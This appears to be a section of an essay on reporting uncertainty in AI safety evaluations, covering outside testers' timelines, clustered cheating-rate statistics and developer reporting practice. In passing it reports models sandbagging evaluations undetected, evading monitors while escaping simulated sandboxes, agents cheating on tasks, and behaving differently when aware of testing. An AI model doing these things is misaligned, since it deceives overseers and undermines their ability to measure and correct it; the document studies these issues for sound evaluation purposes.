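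OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This does not show that the model does so unprompted. Still, finding no sign of deliberate underperformance in its reasoning is weaker evidence for ruling out a capability than it was for earlier models, and larger samples would not fix this.

### Outside evaluators

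Outside evaluators can test a model without a stake in its launch, but they depend on the developer for access and often have little time. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives an unusually clear timetable. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

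SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. One version had no biological classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous requests), another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full production safeguards. Running the same benchmark on each version gives a paired comparison of the safeguards. When asked for help with evading screening, an early version without classifiers rarely refused, while every version with production safeguards always refused. The model's own training therefore provided little protection against these requests.

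After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the benchmark. That perfect score is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first attempt, because OpenAI already knew where the problem was. A narrow fix for these requests and a general improvement would give the same score. Testing the new version on different requests could show which change OpenAI had made.

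SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. Its full technical report adds the benchmark results, methods and limitations. Publishing these separately from the developer's system card lets readers check the card's description of the findings.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports results both in developers' cards and in its own research. The GPT-6.2 card, for example, has a section on misaligned behaviour that the institute found. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did if it had access only to their actions. A claim about such a trend should include an uncertainty interval for the paired change between models in the same sandboxes.

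### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, so it is not a complete outsider.

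Suppose that each agent ran 40 times in every scenario, for 1,000 runs in total. GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated 8 times and Fable 41 times. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the 3.3-point gap would be 0.7 points, and the gap would be highly significant. But some scenarios probably tempt an agent much more than others, so runs within a scenario will tend to agree. With an intraclass correlation of ρ, K runs in each scenario multiply the variance by

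1 + (K − 1)ρ

| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Independent runs that would be as informative | Standard error of the gap | z value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 204 | 1.5 points | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 79 | 2.4 points | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 3.1 points | 1.1 |

*An invented example with 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios, the same correlation for both agents and no pairing.*

At a correlation of 0.3, the lead is no longer statistically significant when generalized to scenarios of this kind, and more runs in the same 25 scenarios would hardly change that.

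A single scenario could account for the whole gap. If Fable cheated in every run of one scenario, that would produce its 4% rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of its runs of the same scenario. Both agents would then have almost never cheated in the other 24 scenarios, and an evaluation without that one would have shown a tie.

The gap could also come from small differences in most scenarios, which would be far stronger evidence. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the lower rate in 20 of the 25 and Fable in the other 5, a sign test (which treats each scenario as a coin toss) would give p = 0.004. The test cannot reach significance unless the agents' rates differ in at least six scenarios. Readers would therefore learn much more from a table with one row per scenario than from extra decimal places in the overall rates.

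If the claim is only about the 25 scenarios as written, it concerns benchmark accuracy. Differences between the scenarios then don't matter, and 1,000 runs per agent would be more than enough to establish the gap. A company whose agents will face exactly these situations could rely on the ranking. Most users need generalized accuracy, because for them the scenarios represent many others. By the rule for zero successes, even an agent that never cheated in any of the 25 might cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios.

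The largest differences in the tracker are too big to be noise, even if runs of the same scenario are perfectly correlated. To cheat in 50.9% of runs, Grok must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios. If each scenario counted as a single observation, Grok's rate would still have a standard error of only about 10 points, far too small to explain a 50-point gap. The order of the two worst agents is less certain. Under the same assumption, and without pairing their results by scenario, their 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 14 points.

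A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Astra's low rate in the tracker may therefore partly reflect caution during testing, and running more scenarios would not remove that bias.

### Guidance without force

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Evaluators who followed it would avoid the ambiguity in results like Gray Swan's.

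NIST is not a regulator, and its guidance doesn't oblige laboratories to report anything. The guidance can still matter if customers or governments write it into contracts, or if journal editors and leaderboard operators ask for it. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy would be a good place to start, because stating it takes one sentence and no new data.

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is more specific about human baselines. The two complement each other, because a precise interval for a model's score doesn't help much if the human score beside it comes from three people with unknown skills.

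### Variance reduction in laboratory testing

Laboratories use some variance reduction techniques. In 2024, Google reported milestone scores for its Gemma 2 models, which is a form of splitting. Developers also commonly run a new model and its predecessor on the same tasks, and publishing the paired differences would make these comparisons more precise without extra runs.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which are safety tests, draw on difficult conversations from real use, so failures are much more common in them than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that the error rates are therefore not representative of average use. Importance sampling also oversamples cases where failures are likely, but it then weights the results to correct for the oversampling, which OpenAI's tests do not do. If such difficult conversations make up one in 1,000 of all conversations, and a model mishandles 10% of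 them, they contribute one mishandled conversation in every 10,000 overall.

To estimate the overall rate, OpenAI would add a random sample of ordinary conversations and weight each group by its share of traffic. Only OpenAI has the records needed to calculate those shares, but it could publish the weighted estimate and its interval without revealing any conversation. It would also need to correct for how it chose the difficult cases, since it built the tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly.

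Control variates would suit comparisons between successive releases, because a developer already has the older model's results on the same tasks. Duplicate dealing has fewer uses here, because most tests in system cards don't have opposing sides that agents could swap.

### Reasons for leaving detail out

Repeating a long agent evaluation is expensive. At the prices quoted for ARC-AGI-3, ten repeats would cost $190,000 to $260,000. This is a good reason to publish a single run, but it doesn't justify omitting the error bar, because the standard error can be calculated from the spread of results across tasks in that run.

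Time is a more serious constraint. SecureBio delivered its final report a week after receiving the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the launch followed four days later. Large new human baselines are impossible on that schedule, but developers can still report counts and intervals. They can also add detail later. OpenAI changed its GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the month of publication, so it could also add a file of results by task after the launch.

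A developer can publish the results for each task, such as "task 17: 3 successes in 10 runs", without revealing the questions or answers. Publishing the tasks themselves is riskier, because those in a biological test could help an attacker and future models can train on any private task that is released. If the pattern of results is itself sensitive, for example because it shows which step of an attack a model can't do, the developer can publish only the number of tasks, the interval and the threshold, and give the full table to a trusted evaluator to confirm the calculation.

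Uncertainty is hardest to report when a verdict rests on judgement, because no standard formula gives an error bar for a verdict that combines several kinds of evidence. OpenAI describes its main cybersecurity tests as evaluations that "inform" the assessment, and Google labels its reviews of AI research and loss of control "holistic". Using a single threshold score instead would often be worse, since it would ignore useful evidence such as staff experience and outside tests.

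A developer can still make the judgement easier to check. Before testing begins, it can write down which results would change the decision and in which direction. Then, before discussing the case, several assessors can each estimate the probability that the model is above the threshold. If their estimates range from 5% to 40%, a final finding of "below the threshold" is much less certain than it sounds.
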